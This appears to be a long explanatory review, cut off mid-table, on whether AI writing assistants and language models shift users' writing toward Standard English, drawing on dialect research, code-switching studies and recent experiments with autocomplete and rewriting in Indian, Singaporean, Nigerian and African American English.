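# Do Writing Assistants Push Users Toward Standard English and Conventional Self-Presentation?

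## Standard English, code-switching and what counts as pressure

Writing assistants suggest, correct, rewrite or draft text. They include phone autocomplete, grammar checkers such as Grammarly, and general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which many people now use for the same tasks. Most of these tools produce standard English, the kind that schools teach and employers expect. People who grew up speaking another variety, learned English as a second language, or have unusual writing habits may therefore end up with text that reads more like everyone else's. This can help them, since many readers reward standard English, but they can also lose something. It is often hard to tell how much of the change the software caused, because people adjusted their English to suit teachers and bosses long before these tools existed.

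### Dialect, register and idiolect

A dialect is a variety of a language that a region or social group shares, with its own regular grammar, vocabulary and sounds. A register is the style that suits a situation. The same person might text a friend "running late sorry!!" and write to a landlord "I apologize for the delay and expect to arrive by three." An idiolect is one person's set of language habits. David Kaczynski came to suspect that his brother Ted was the Unabomber partly because the bomber's published manifesto contained "cool-headed logicians," a phrase Ted used.

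Software can alter any of these. A user who asks for a more formal email is asking for a change of register. But formal written English is nearly always in the standard dialect, so a tool that raises the register also tends to change the dialect, and may make the idiolect less distinctive.

African American English (AAE), which many but not all Black Americans speak, has regular grammar, though outsiders often take it for careless speech. In AAE, "Sue be singing" means that Sue usually sings. It leaves open whether she is singing now; for that, a speaker says "Sue singing" or "Sue is singing." Linguists call this the habitual *be*, and speakers follow limits on its use without being taught them. *African American English*, a survey chapter on the dialect's grammar, contrasts "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands," which speakers accept, with the same sentence about a single pool, which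 they reject. The plural works because pools can be found behind choir stands in one church after another, while a single pool stays where it was built, so its being there is not a recurring event.

Children who speak AAE learn early that *be* marks habitual action. The researcher Janice Jackson showed five- and six-year-olds a picture in which Elmo eats cookies while Cookie Monster, who is famous for eating them, has none. Asked "Who is eating cookies?", both AAE speakers and standard English speakers chose Elmo. Asked "Who be eating cookies?", most of the AAE speakers chose Cookie Monster, while most of the others still chose Elmo. An editor or a program that "corrects" *Sue be singing* to *Sue is singing*, rather than *Sue usually sings*, therefore changes the meaning.

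### The idea of one correct English

Standardizing a language means admitting one variant of each form and excluding the others, as the linguist James Milroy (2007) explained in *The Ideology of the Standard Language*. Uniformity alone gives no reason to prefer "you were" to "you was," since either would work if everyone used it. The choice depends on who uses each form. On Milroy's account, prestige belongs first to groups of speakers, and people then attribute it to the forms they associate with those groups. These groups need not be the richest. Milroy thought that people who make their living by communicating widely, such as lawyers, journalists and business people, do most to settle what becomes standard, and he noted that upper-class Boston and New York speech had no effect on American broadcast pronunciation.

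Milroy and the linguist Lesley Milroy gave the name *standard language ideology* to the belief, which grows up around this process, that one uniform variety of a language is correct and the others are faulty versions of it. People who hold this view seldom recognize it as a belief, and take it as fact that "I saw it" is right and "I seen it" is wrong. If asked why, they may say that *seen* is a participle. Milroy sees this as a justification made after the fact. Nothing in the nature of language prevents *seen* from being a past tense, and "I seen it" would be correct if the standard had settled on it. The arbitrariness is clearest in spelling, where Samuel Johnson's eighteenth-century dictionary accepted both *soap* and *sope*.

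In *English with an Accent* (1997), the American linguist Rosina Lippi-Green traced the same belief through schools, courts, broadcasting and workplaces. She described the standard as an idealized, uniform way of speaking, modeled on writing and drawn mostly from upper-middle-class speech. She also argued that conversation takes work from both sides, but that listeners from the dominant group often feel entitled to decline their share and then blame the speaker's accent when they fail to understand. Milroy argued that few employers would now openly reject an applicant for race or class, yet many still feel free to reject one for "bad grammar." Since users of non-standard forms are often poor or from a minority, the effect can be much the same.

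Linguists hold, in a fairly narrow sense, that no variety is inherently better than another. In 1996 the school board of Oakland, California, voted to take AAE into account when teaching standard English, and the public reaction was harsh. The following month the Linguistic Society of America, in its *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997), declared AAE "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties" and rejected labels such as "lazy" and "broken English." One linguist who voted for the resolution wrote in Discover that the field's founding principle is to describe how people talk without judging how they should. Many people find American English professional, AAE streetwise and Indian English nerdy, but such impressions are poor evidence because, as Piller (2015) observed in *Language Ideologies*, nobody can confirm or refute them.

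Standard English is still useful. The same resolution recognized benefits in learning it and asked for resources for everyone who wants to master it. Milroy, too, thought a standard highly functional, because far more people understand it than understand any local dialect and because it serves for law, science and trade. Teachers still argue over whether to teach it as the norm. Some sociolinguists also find the concept of a standard ideology too sweeping, since it assumes that very different languages pass through the same stages and treats the result as harmful without first showing the harm. A narrower claim is enough for discussing writing tools. A sentence in AAE departs from a convention that readers may or may not enforce, but it contains no error that a program could detect by examining its logic.

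People enforce Standard English most strictly in writing. Printed usage is nearly uniform, while pronunciation varies enormously, and people tolerate variation least in spelling. Dictionaries and usage handbooks long maintained this uniformity, and some condemned ordinary English such as "It's me." Grammar checkers now do the same job, but they underline sentences without being asked, whereas a writer had to open a handbook.

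### Code-switching and its returns

The sociologist Erving Goffman, in *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1956), compared social life to the theater. People perform for an audience, manage the impression they make, and relax backstage, as waiters do in the kitchen. Goffman distinguished the expressions a person *gives*, which they deliberately tell others, from those a person *gives off*, which observers read as signs of what the person is really like. A job applicant gives a list of past employers but also gives off an impression through spelling and phrasing, which are mostly what a writing assistant changes.

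Code-switching is a form of this management in which people change their dialect, register or manner to fit an audience, often to avoid being judged badly. Linguists also use the word for moving between two languages in one conversation. Harvard Business Review's *The Costs of Code-switching* counts appearance and behavior as well as speech, and mentions Black students who use standard English in the classroom and AAE with their friends, which raises their standing with both audiences.

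Estimates of how common code-switching is depend on the question asked. In a Pew Research Center survey that Amina Dunn reported in 2019, 48 percent of Black college graduates said they often or sometimes felt the need to change how they talk around people of other races, compared with 37 percent of Black adults without a degree. A third of White adults said the same, so adjusting one's speech is partly just what people do in company. Threlkeld's *New Survey Data Reveals How Code-Switching Affects Black Employees* reports that 34 percent of Black employees in a December 2023 Harris Poll had code-switched at work, compared with 20 percent of all respondents. Fortune's *Can you really bring your whole self to work* (2019) cites a survey of 300 Black college-educated employees, which found that they played down their racial identity even in companies where they were equally represented.

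McCluney, Durkee and colleagues (2021), in *To be, or not to be…Black*, ran two experiments on whether code-switching makes Black employees seem more professional. Black and White participants imagined that they had just joined a law firm and listened to a voicemail from a Black colleague about how to succeed there. Ellwood (2021), in *Black employees are perceived as more professional when they adjust their behavior*, reports that the colleague was Lamar Matthew Jackson for men and La'Keisha Renee Jackson for women. The colleague either had or had not adjusted their name, hairstyle and way of speaking toward White norms. The second experiment used an email instead. In both, Black and White participants rated the colleague who code-switched as more professional. In the email experiment, Black participants rated the colleague who did not switch more favorably than White participants did, but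 still below the one who switched.

Because name, hair and speech changed together, the experiment cannot show how much of the reward was due to speech alone. Participants also gave their opinion of each change separately. Both groups approved of changing one's speech and disapproved of changing one's name, but they were divided on hair. People seem to think a professional may reasonably set dialect aside, roughly as Milroy would have predicted.

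An experiment by the linguist Sharese King isolates the effect of speech with a matched guise, in which listeners hear the same person speak in two varieties, so that any difference in their ratings must come from the variety. A 32-year-old Black professor recorded a two-minute, alibi-style account of a weekend, once in AAE and once in mainstream English, and 116 undergraduates each heard one recording. Those who heard AAE were more likely to think the speaker was poorly educated and involved in a gang, but their ratings of credibility and trustworthiness did not shift similarly. Across both recordings, most listeners thought the professor had no college degree, so switching to mainstream English only partly improved their impressions.

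Research on wages points in a similar direction. In *Speech Patterns and Racial Wage Inequality*, the economist Jeffrey Grogger (2011) had anonymous listeners judge recordings of workers' voices. Black workers whom listeners distinctly identified as Black earned about 12 percent less than White workers with similar measured skills and family background, while Black workers whom listeners did not distinctly identify earned essentially the same as comparable White workers. This looks like a wage penalty for sounding Black. However, according to the University of Chicago's summary of his later work, *New research finds speech affects earnings*, Grogger found that Black speakers of a mainstream dialect tend to hold jobs that involve intensive interaction with other people, and that such jobs pay more. Part of the gap may therefore come from which jobs people get or seek. These findings concern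 speech, and a voice carries far more cues to race than an email does.

The harms of code-switching are harder to measure. McCluney and colleagues warn that it may harm Black employees socially and psychologically and reinforce the link between whiteness and professionalism, but their experiments measured raters' opinions, so they could not show how switching affects the person who does it. Nitschinsk, Hewett and colleagues (2026) asked people about their own experience in *Why might members of racially minoritized groups seek anonymity*, which reports three online surveys of 1,107 people in majority-White countries. The surveys measured code-switching with items such as "I alter the way I speak," along with burnout from contact with White people and emotional labor, meaning the effort of hiding bad feelings and displaying good ones.

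Black participants in the second survey averaged 4.51 on the seven-point code-switching scale, and White participants averaged 3.72. (The column headings in the article's table swap the groups, but the text and the first survey confirm that these figures are the right way round.) Whether a difference of 0.79 is large depends on how much individual scores vary. Cohen's *d*, the most common effect size, accounts for this by dividing the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The standard deviations here were 1.30 and 1.15, or about 1.23 combined, so *d* = 0.79 / 1.23, roughly 0.64. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The two groups differ clearly, but their scores still overlap a great deal.

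In the first survey, people who code-switched more also reported more emotional labor and more burnout. In the third, the link between code-switching and burnout was weaker, with a correlation of 0.14, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Average burnout was also low. Surveys like these can't show whether code-switching causes burnout or whether people who face more prejudice both code-switch more and burn out more. People who reported more everyday discrimination did score higher on all three measures. So the evidence that code-switching is rewarded is experimental and fairly consistent, at least for perceived professionalism, while the evidence that it harms people rests on self-reports.

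### How the tools produce text

Writing assistants step in at different stages. Some suggest words as a person types, showing gray text after the cursor that one keystroke accepts. The writer is still the author of the sentence, but accepting each suggestion takes less effort than thinking of something else. Others rewrite finished text. A grammar checker proposes changes one at a time and lets the user refuse each, whereas a chatbot asked to "polish this" usually returns a whole new version, which the user must compare with the original line by line to see what was lost. Assistants can also draft the whole text from a request or some notes. There is then no original wording to preserve, and the writer's own language survives only in the instructions and any later edits.

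Most current assistants run on a language model, a program that estimates which word, or often only part of a word, is likely to come next. Given "I look forward to," it might put 60 percent on "hearing," 20 percent on "meeting" and a tiny share on each of thousands of other words. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers train the model on an enormous body of writing, repeatedly adjusting it to give more probability to the words that actually came next. Phrasings that are common in that writing become likely in the output. Much of the writing is edited prose in standard English, so the model starts out less likely to produce a wording that is common in Lagos or in AAE conversation but rare in print.

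A model at this stage continues text but does not reliably follow requests. Developers next train it on examples of good answers, and then on preferences. People, or often now another model following written principles, compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A separate program learns from many such choices to score answers, and the developers adjust the language model toward answers that score well. Even if nobody has decided that dialect is undesirable, a model whose judges tend to favor tidy, courteous, explicit prose will tend to write that way for everybody, including users who wanted something else.

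Researchers often use semantic similarity, a score for how close two texts are in meaning, to check whether a rewrite has kept the writer's meaning. A program turns each text into a long list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings, and then compares the lists. The usual comparison is the cosine, which multiplies the lists together item by item, adds up the results, and divides by the length of each list (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers). For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 12 + 12 = 24, each length is 5, and the score is 24/25, or 0.96. "The meeting is off" should score high against "We have canceled the meeting" and low against "The soup is cold." The measure is coarse. "Sue be singing" and "Sue is singing" would probably get a high score although they make different claims, and a high score does not mean that the text still sounds like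 its author.

### Three things "pressure" can mean

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to fix the spelling in "My auntie be cooking on Sundays" and receives "My aunt cooks every Sunday." The original had no spelling errors, but the tool changed the dialect and replaced "auntie" with "aunt." This is change by default, meaning the tool makes it unless told otherwise. The user can undo it if they notice and care enough. Researchers measure it by comparing the input with the output under an ordinary request.

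The case is different if the user wrote "keep my dialect and my wording" and the tool still returned the sentence in Standard English. The tool has then gone against an instruction, and the developer cannot reply that the user was free to ask for something else, because the user did ask. A test of this has to include the instruction, so studies that only request a "polish" cannot show whether it happens, however much the text changed.

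Finally, the pressure may come from readers. A hiring manager who prefers standard English rewards applicants for using it, and an applicant may turn to an assistant for that reason and be pleased with the result. The code-switching experiments concern this kind of pressure, and they involved no writing software. If a company has a language model read applications, any bias the model has against a dialect adds to the reward for sounding standard. An assistant makes conforming easier, which generally leads people to do it more, and it may also raise readers' expectations if enough applicants send polished letters. Developers can change a default or fix a failure to follow instructions, but they can't change a hiring manager's preferences by adjusting the software.

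The three often occur together. A writer who accepts the default because of the readers leaves the same record of accepted suggestions as one who never noticed them. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the result with what the writer, or a human editor, would have done without the tool. If an assistant strips eight of ten dialect features from a cover letter, and a proofreader given the same request would have stripped seven, the tool has removed one more than the proofreader would have. If the writer would have removed all ten unaided, as many code-switchers would, the tool has caused no extra removals and may have left in two features the writer would have cut.

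That comparison is easy to get wrong in either direction. Writers who expect judgment may adjust their English before they open the program, so a study that begins with the text they paste in will miss any changes they have already made. Human editors have lived in the same standard language culture as everyone else, so a tool that changes no more than they do adds no new kind of pressure. It may, however, apply the existing pressure to far more sentences, including many that no editor would have seen.

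## Autocomplete and rewriting in Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English

English has long been a language of schools, courts and offices in India, Singapore and Nigeria, and each country has its own norms for using it. Linguists call such established national varieties World Englishes. An Indian manager may *prepone* a meeting (move it earlier) or ask a colleague to "do the needful" (whatever the task requires). Singaporeans *chope* (reserve) a seat and add the particle *lah* to adjust how forceful a remark sounds. Each country also has everyday speech that is further from textbook English, such as Singlish in Singapore. Many Nigerians speak Nigerian Pidgin, which linguists treat as a separate language.

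Software built mainly around American English can mistake any of this for error. In *Perceptions of Language Technology Failures from South Asian English Speakers*, Holt, Held and Yang found that speakers of South Asian Englishes were more likely than speakers of Standard American English to recall failures of language technology, and more likely to mention specific problems with written tools. But recalled failures are a poor measure of how much a tool changes a text, because users may not notice anything wrong even when the changes are large. Measuring the change requires comparing the text with what similar people write unaided.

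### An experiment with autocomplete

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, compared Indians and Americans writing with and without AI suggestions. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. All of them had been born in their country and had always lived there. The researchers randomly assigned 36 Indians and 29 Americans to write with suggestions, and 24 Indians and 29 Americans to write without them. After the writing tasks, everyone filled in a questionnaire on personal values, and the Indians and Americans differed on eight of the ten values.

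Each participant wrote four short texts in English of at least fifty words each. Three were about a favorite food, celebrity or public figure, and festival or holiday. The fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave, with a reason. The researchers based these tasks on the "cultural onion" of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, in which visible things such as food form the outer layers of a culture and values form the core. They expected the email to bring out values, such as how much deference an employee owes a superior.

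Whenever a writer in the assisted group paused for a tenth of a second, the program sent the text so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and displayed a continuation of up to ten words in gray. Writers could press Tab to accept it, or dismiss it by pressing Escape or continuing to type. After accepting a suggestion, they had to type at least one character before the next one appeared, so nobody could finish an essay by pressing Tab repeatedly. The program logged every suggestion and what the writer did with it. The instructions to GPT-4o gave the essay topic but no country. The model offered Western examples by default and switched to Indian ones once the text gave an Indian context. In a trial, the researchers saw the same behavior when they added "Give American suggestions" to the instructions.

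The 65 assisted writers saw 12,015 suggestions and accepted 1,476, or about one in eight. They dismissed most of the others within half a second, probably without reading them. Even so, suggested characters made up 53 percent of the average Indian essay and 42 percent of the average American one. Indians also accepted a larger share of the suggestions per task, 25 percent compared with 19 percent for Americans.

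Agarwal and colleagues measured how often people altered suggestions they had accepted by checking whether each one survived word for word in the finished text. At least one had changed or disappeared in 63.5 percent of the Indians' tasks and 59.4 percent of the Americans', and the researchers inferred that the suggestions suited Indians less well. The evidence for this is poor, because they drew 100 random resamples of the tasks and ran a significance test that treated each resample as a new observation. With enough resamples, such a test will find almost any gap significant. The experiment had 144 assisted tasks by Indians and 116 by Americans, so the four-point gap has a standard error of about six points and could easily be due to chance.

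Suggestions cut the average Indian participant's time on a task from 278 seconds to 180, or 35 percent, and the average American's from 232 seconds to 161, or 30 percent. The two savings did not differ significantly. The paper's abstract nonetheless reports greater efficiency gains for Americans, based on words written per second divided by the number of suggestions accepted, in essays with no more than seven acceptances. This measure uses the writer's whole speed instead of the speed that suggestions added. Indian participants wrote more slowly even without suggestions and accepted more of them, so they would score lower even if each suggestion helped them just as much. The safer conclusion is that both groups finished a short text more than a minute sooner with suggestions.

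### Changes of topic and changes of language

The essays also became more alike. The researchers scored the semantic similarity of every pair of Indian and American essays on the same topic, and the average rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them, an effect size of 0.44. Similarity also rose within each group, though somewhat less, so part of the change comes from people borrowing from the same source.

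A higher similarity score between Indian and American essays could mean that Indians moved toward Americans or the reverse. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared assisted Indians with unaided Americans, and assisted Americans with unaided Indians. Suggestions brought Indian essays closer to unaided American writing by an effect size of 0.22, and American essays closer to unaided Indian writing by 0.12. Indian essays moved more, as the researchers expected, though both shifts are small. The significance tests also overstate the certainty, because they treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent when the unaided pairs, for example, come from only 53 people.

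Indians took more of their text from the model, so their writing would probably have changed more even if its suggestions had been no more American than Indian. Agarwal and colleagues count this heavier reliance as part of the finding because people in different countries do use the same tool differently. That is reasonable for studying what happens when a company releases one autocomplete feature worldwide, but less helpful for judging how American the suggestions were.

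The suggested examples were plainly American or Western. The first food that the model suggested to Indians was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. No Indian writer ended up choosing the first celebrity it suggested. Most people still wrote about what they liked, although three assisted Indians named sushi as a favorite food and no unaided Indian did. Christmas was the choice of 3 of 24 unaided Indians and 5 of 36 assisted ones, nearly the same share. Thirteen of the 24 unaided Indians picked an Indian public figure, compared with 16 of the 36 assisted ones. The researchers say these numbers are too small for strong conclusions about changed preferences.

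Some assisted writers also described the same subjects in more generic terms. One unaided writer described celebrating Diwali by worshipping the goddess Laxmi, lighting earthen lamps and eating sweets for at least four days. An assisted writer also mentioned lamps and fireworks, but much of the rest, including "family gatherings and joyous celebrations," new clothes and gifts, could describe almost any holiday. An unaided essay on biryani, a spiced rice dish, specified the Malabar style and named accompaniments such as raita and date chutney, while an assisted one praised "rich flavors and spices." The researchers chose these examples by hand, so they don't show how common the pattern was.

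The email task is the best test of whether language changed as well as topic, because it did not ask about a food or a festival. Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple program to guess a writer's country from the text. On all four tasks together, its accuracy fell from 90.6 percent for unaided texts to 83.5 percent for assisted ones. On the emails alone, it fell from 82.9 percent to 60. Indians wrote 36 of the 65 assisted emails, so always answering "Indian" would have been right 55 percent of the time. The assisted emails therefore contained very little that still revealed the writer's country.

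The change here was probably in stock phrasing. The most common suggestions for the email included fragments of standard office correspondence, such as "finds you well" and "request a two-week." Some difference in content may remain, since one person may ask for leave for a family wedding and another for a vacation, and the semantic similarity scores and the guessing program both respond to meaning as well as wording. The researchers tried to rule this out by running the program on randomly chosen parts of the numerical representation, as few as 12 of its 3,072 numbers, and the gap between assisted and unaided texts persisted. But such a representation spreads topic across all its numbers, so any random subset still contains some information about topic.

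The experiment did not count features of Indian English, so it cannot show whether the Indian writers lost any. The closest measure was a check with LanguageTool, which applies more than 6,000 grammar rules. Suggestions reduced the number of flagged errors about equally in both countries, though the drop was statistically significant only for the Americans. Grammar correction alone therefore does not explain why the essays converged. Suggestions also raised the variety of vocabulary in Indian essays to the American level, which many teachers would call an improvement. The study provides evidence that suggestions changed phrasing and manner, at least in short, fairly conventional texts, but only weak evidence that people changed their topics.

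### The identity erasure rate

In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) counted linguistic features. They compiled 108 expressions typical of the three varieties from the linguistic literature: 52 Indian, 32 Singaporean and 24 Nigerian. They sorted these into vocabulary ("prepone"), politeness and social positioning ("kindly," "lah") and grammar ("discuss about"). They then gathered 1,490 emails, social media posts and news articles, including 539 American texts for comparison, and had five language models rewrite each one. All five were small models that anyone can download and run, with seven or eight billion parameters each.

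Each of the five models received three requests. One asked it to make the text "more professional & grammatically correct," another asked only for better clarity and grammar, and the third asked for the same while "preserving cultural voice & regional expressions." This produced 22,350 rewrites.

To score a rewrite, Navneet and colleagues count the listed expressions, or markers, before and after. The identity erasure rate is the share that has gone:

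identity erasure rate = (markers in the original − markers in the rewrite) / markers in the original

The paper's example is an Indian office request, "Kindly do the needful & revert back at the earliest," which a model rewrites as "Please complete the task & respond promptly." The original has three markers: "kindly," "do the needful" and "revert back." The rewrite has none, so the removal rate is (3 − 0) / 3 = 1. A rewrite that kept only "revert back" would score (3 − 1) / 3, or 0.67.

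How much the sender loses depends on the reader. Many Americans take *revert* to mean going back to an earlier state and may be puzzled by "do the needful", so the rewrite prevents a misunderstanding with an American client. An Indian colleague would have understood the original. According to Navneet and colleagues, "kindly" in Indian English also expresses respect toward someone higher up, and the colleague may find "respond promptly" curt. The identity erasure rate is the same for both readers and does not vary with how much a marker matters socially.

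Under the "professional" request, the models removed 71.5 percent of politeness markers, 56.3 percent of grammar markers and 37.1 percent of vocabulary markers. The collection had 198 politeness markers, and each went through five models, which made 708 removals out of a possible 990. For example, "Respected sir" became "Hello." The researchers had predicted this order, reasoning that a model that preserves a message's content will keep words that name things and drop words that only mark a relationship.

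A simpler explanation is that the request asked for professional text, which invites changes to greetings and courtesies, where business registers differ most visibly. A human editor in London or New York given the same request might well have replaced "Respected sir" too. Nobody gave the texts to human editors, so it is unknown how much of the 71.5 percent is peculiar to the models.

The results for the other two requests partly support this. The average identity erasure rate was 11.56 percent when the request asked for professional text, 9.34 percent when it asked only for clarity and grammar, and 8.21 percent when it also asked the model to preserve regional expressions. The paper reports the drop from 11.56 to 8.21 percent as a 29 percent reduction. About two thirds of that drop came from no longer asking for "professional" text, and the rest came from the instruction to preserve the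 writer's expressions.

### Problems with the numbers

These averages are hard to reconcile with the counts of markers. Navneet and colleagues report an average rate of 10.26 percent across all rewrites, but their table of markers lists 1,657 removals out of 3,120 chances under the "professional" request, or 53.1 percent. Differences between requests cannot explain a gap that wide, since the average for the "professional" request alone is only 11.56 percent.

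The most likely cause is texts with no markers. The removal rate is undefined for these texts, because computing it would mean dividing by zero, and the researchers write that they left them out. But their tables list 1,490 texts for every model, which is the entire collection, including the American texts. If the unmarked texts were counted as zeros, a removal rate of 53.1 percent would produce an average of 11.56 with about two markers in each of some 325 texts, or about 22 percent of the collection. In that case, the 10.26 percent mostly reflects how rare the markers were, and 53.1 percent is the better estimate of how often they were removed.

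The researchers also write that they selected only texts containing at least one marker, but they count 624 markers in 1,490 texts. Excluding the American texts leaves 951, so at least 327 of the Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian texts had no marker. The averages are slightly inconsistent too. Each of the three requests produced the same number of rewrites, so the overall average should be 9.7 percent, not 10.26.

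The 29 percent reduction is more reliable than the averages it comes from, because zeros would lower the averages for all three requests by the same proportion. If it applies to the rate for actual markers, asking the models to preserve regional expressions would lower removals from 53 percent to about 38 percent. They would still have removed more than a third of the markers, against the user's instruction. These are small models, and larger commercial ones may follow such a request better.

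Keeping a word may not preserve its meaning. Navneet and colleagues describe "false preservation," in which a rewrite retains "kindly" but flattens the hierarchical respect it expressed into ordinary politeness. In Mistral-7B's rewrites, the share of such cases rose from 8 to 23 percent when the request asked for preservation. The identity erasure rate counts all of these cases as successes. The same problem affects a fix that the researchers tried on 200 texts, forcing the model to copy the markers into its output. The fix cut the rate by 47 percent, which is unsurprising because the rate measures whether the markers are kept.

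The paper's main argument is that an assistant can keep a writer's markers without losing meaning. Its comparison of requests supports this, because semantic similarity to the original was slightly higher under the preservation request (0.755) than under the "professional" one (0.742). Across the five models, however, those that removed more markers stayed closer to the original meaning. Mistral-7B removed the most, at an average rate of 20.5 percent, and had the highest similarity (0.857), while Qwen3-8B removed the least (3.5 percent) and had the lowest (0.589). A similarity of 0.589 is low for what should be a light edit. A model might get such low scores on both measures by repeating the original sentence and surrounding it with commentary, which would keep every marker without helping the writer, so a low identity erasure rate does not prove that a model edits well.

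No speakers of the three varieties judged the rewrites. The researchers used pattern matching and another language model to check whether markers had survived, and they acknowledge that neither can replace speakers' judgment. The study included only 89 Nigerian texts, so it provides little evidence about Nigerian English in particular.

### Whether models can write these varieties

An editing tool can keep someone's Indian English by leaving the words alone, but a tool that drafts or continues text has to produce the variety itself, and by default most models do not. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote each of 287 requests in standard English and in six other varieties, including Singlish and Nigerian Pidgin, and measured how far a model's replies shifted with the request. A score of 1 means the replies differ as much as the requests do, and 0 means they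 do not differ at all.

The researchers tested OLMo-2-7B, whose developers have published every stage of its training. Before it was trained to follow instructions, it matched a user's Singlish vocabulary only slightly, scoring 0.051. Training on examples of good answers lowered the score to nearly zero. Across ten families of open models, the next stage, preference training, favored matching a user's British or Australian spelling over matching Singlish. The developers may not have intended this, since fewer than one percent of the prompts in the preference data that the researchers examined contained any dialect. Five commercial chatbots did better with Nigerian Pidgin, scoring between 0.116 and 0.502.

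Pidgin is unsuitable for a Nigerian's report or cover letter, but chatbots may produce it when asked for Nigerian English. In *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (Ugwuanyi, Mair and colleagues, 2026), five sociolinguists discuss how these tools handle varieties of English, and some describe their own trials. Maria Kuteeva asked ChatGPT to put a research article's abstract into Nigerian English and received Pidgin, beginning "People wey dey do research for different areas don dey talk." Esther Airemionkhale, who is Nigerian, gave a paragraph of academic prose to a different chatbot and also got Pidgin. She thinks people often confuse the two as well, and she considers the result a step toward visibility. Christian Mair found that models could not even keep to British spelling for more than a few paragraphs. These are single attempts, some with models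 since replaced. They suggest that models can produce American English and a broad version of the local vernacular, but not the standard Nigerian English that educated Nigerians write, which differs fairly modestly from British English.

*DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on conversations in nine national varieties of English, including Indian and Nigerian but not Singaporean. Free writing in nine varieties is difficult to grade, so the test was multiple choice, and models had to pick the reply that suited the user's variety. Even the strongest models, such as Claude Opus 4.1, were right only about 70 percent of the time. Because choosing a reply is easier than composing one, a model could pass this test and still write poor Indian English. When asked to name the variety, models tended to mistake Indian English for British. Extra training on the researchers'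 own dialogues raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small model, from roughly 30 percent to about 90 percent on the shortest conversations.

In *Stylistic Evolution and LLM Neutrality in Singlish Language*, Foo, Li and colleagues (2026) had small open models continue Singlish conversations, then trained a program to tell the results from real Singaporean text messages sent between 2012 and 2021. A model scored 1 for authenticity if the program could do no better than guess, and 0 if the program was always right. The researchers also wanted the models' Singlish not to belong to any particular year, since the variety was changing. Real messages from consecutive years scored 0.84 when compared in the same way, and messages nine years apart scored only 0.54. Most models could not meet both aims. Those that wrote convincing Singlish leaned toward certain years, and those that didn't tended to write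 generic text. A request for "Singlish" leaves much unspecified, and the study did not cover formal writing, for which Singaporeans would normally use standard English anyway.

Retraining a model on a variety of English makes a difference that people can see. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models further training on about 20 million tokens (words or parts of words) from the International Corpus of English, a collection of speech and writing from many countries. They then trained versions for Indian, Australian and Northern British English on answers that a rule-based program had converted into each variety. Two annotators familiar with Indian English compared the retrained Llama model with one that had received only ordinary instruction training. Excluding ties, they judged the retrained model's replies more dialectal 84 percent of the time. The researchers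 did not test replies in Singaporean or Nigerian English.

A reply can be more dialectal without sounding natural. One of the sample Indian English replies begins "I am understanding that being late can be frustrating," which uses a real feature of the variety but reads like an imitation. Painter and colleagues also rewarded some models directly for using features from a published atlas of English varieties. The training method that produced the most of these features came last when judges compared it with two others. The atlas records which constructions occur somewhere in a variety, but not how often an educated speaker would use them in a written answer.

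Oh and colleagues asked linguists who were native speakers of different varieties of English which grammatical features a model should avoid. For some varieties, the linguists advised against up to 90 percent of the features listed in an atlas of English varieties, including some they recognized as common among users. Other native speakers then compared replies that followed this advice with replies that used everything a user might say. For Nigerian English, they preferred the replies that followed the advice in 91 percent of pairs and the others in 8 percent. For Indian English, the figures were 53 and 6 percent. The remaining pairs were ties.

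Training a model to use dialect with restraint is difficult. Kou and colleagues trained a very small model to prefer dialect replies over standard ones, and its answers to Singlish speakers contained 2.6 times as many of the trained features as the speakers' own messages. It also used dialect with people who had written in standard English. The researchers then added training examples that penalized overuse, which reduced the Singlish to 0.8 times the user's level and removed nearly all the dialect from replies to standard English. But the model still included some dialect features when a user who had written in dialect added "Please answer in Standard English." The method hardly worked on a larger model.

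## Three commercial models rewriting personal stories

Small models removed regional expressions even when told to preserve them. *Voice Under Revision* (Van Nuenen, 2026) tested three larger commercial models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In March 2026, each model rewrote the same 300 personal stories under three different requests, producing 2,700 rewrites.

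The stories come from EmpathicStories, a collection of first-person accounts that researchers compiled to study empathy. Some are transcripts of oral histories, some are posts from Reddit or a Facebook confessions page, and others are more carefully written recollections from a dataset called Hippocorpus. The stories average 244 words. Personal stories suit the question because readers tend to take their contractions, hesitations and repetitions as signs of who is telling the story.

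Van Nuenen used three prompts, asking the model to improve the story while preserving its meaning, to improve it while preserving "the author's voice and emotional tone," or only to rewrite it. The last prompt let van Nuenen check whether the word *improve* was causing the changes.

### Thirteen markers of style

Van Nuenen measured voice with 13 markers taken from research on authorship and register. Two concern function words, grammatical words such as *the*, *of* and *was* that people use whatever the topic. One is their share of all words, and the other is the share of a text made up of the 50 most frequent words.

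Five markers describe vocabulary. MTLD is the average number of words it takes for repetition to lower the share of distinct words to 72 percent. In "I ran and I ran and I fell," that happens at the fifth word, because only three of the first five words are distinct. Honoré's *R* rises with the number of words that appear only once, and Yule's *K* rises with repetition. The other two are average word length and how evenly a text uses different three-letter sequences.

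The syntax and punctuation group includes sentence length, commas and dashes. The register group includes contractions, first-person pronouns and words from a published list of emotion words. The table gives the average change across the three models when they were asked to improve the story.

| Group | Marker | Change | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function words | Share of function words | −8.4% | −1.13 |
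| | Share taken up by the 50 most frequent words | −11.5% | −1.76 |
| Vocabulary | MTLD | +52.7% | +1.59 |
| | Honoré's *R* | +32.7% | +1.74 |
| | Yule's *K* | −19.9% | −0.91 |
| | Word length | +8.5% | +1.50 |
| | Evenness of three-letter sequences | +3.2% | +1.37 |
| Syntax and punctuation | Sentence length | +7.1% | +0.33 |
| | Commas | +66.6% | +1.40 |
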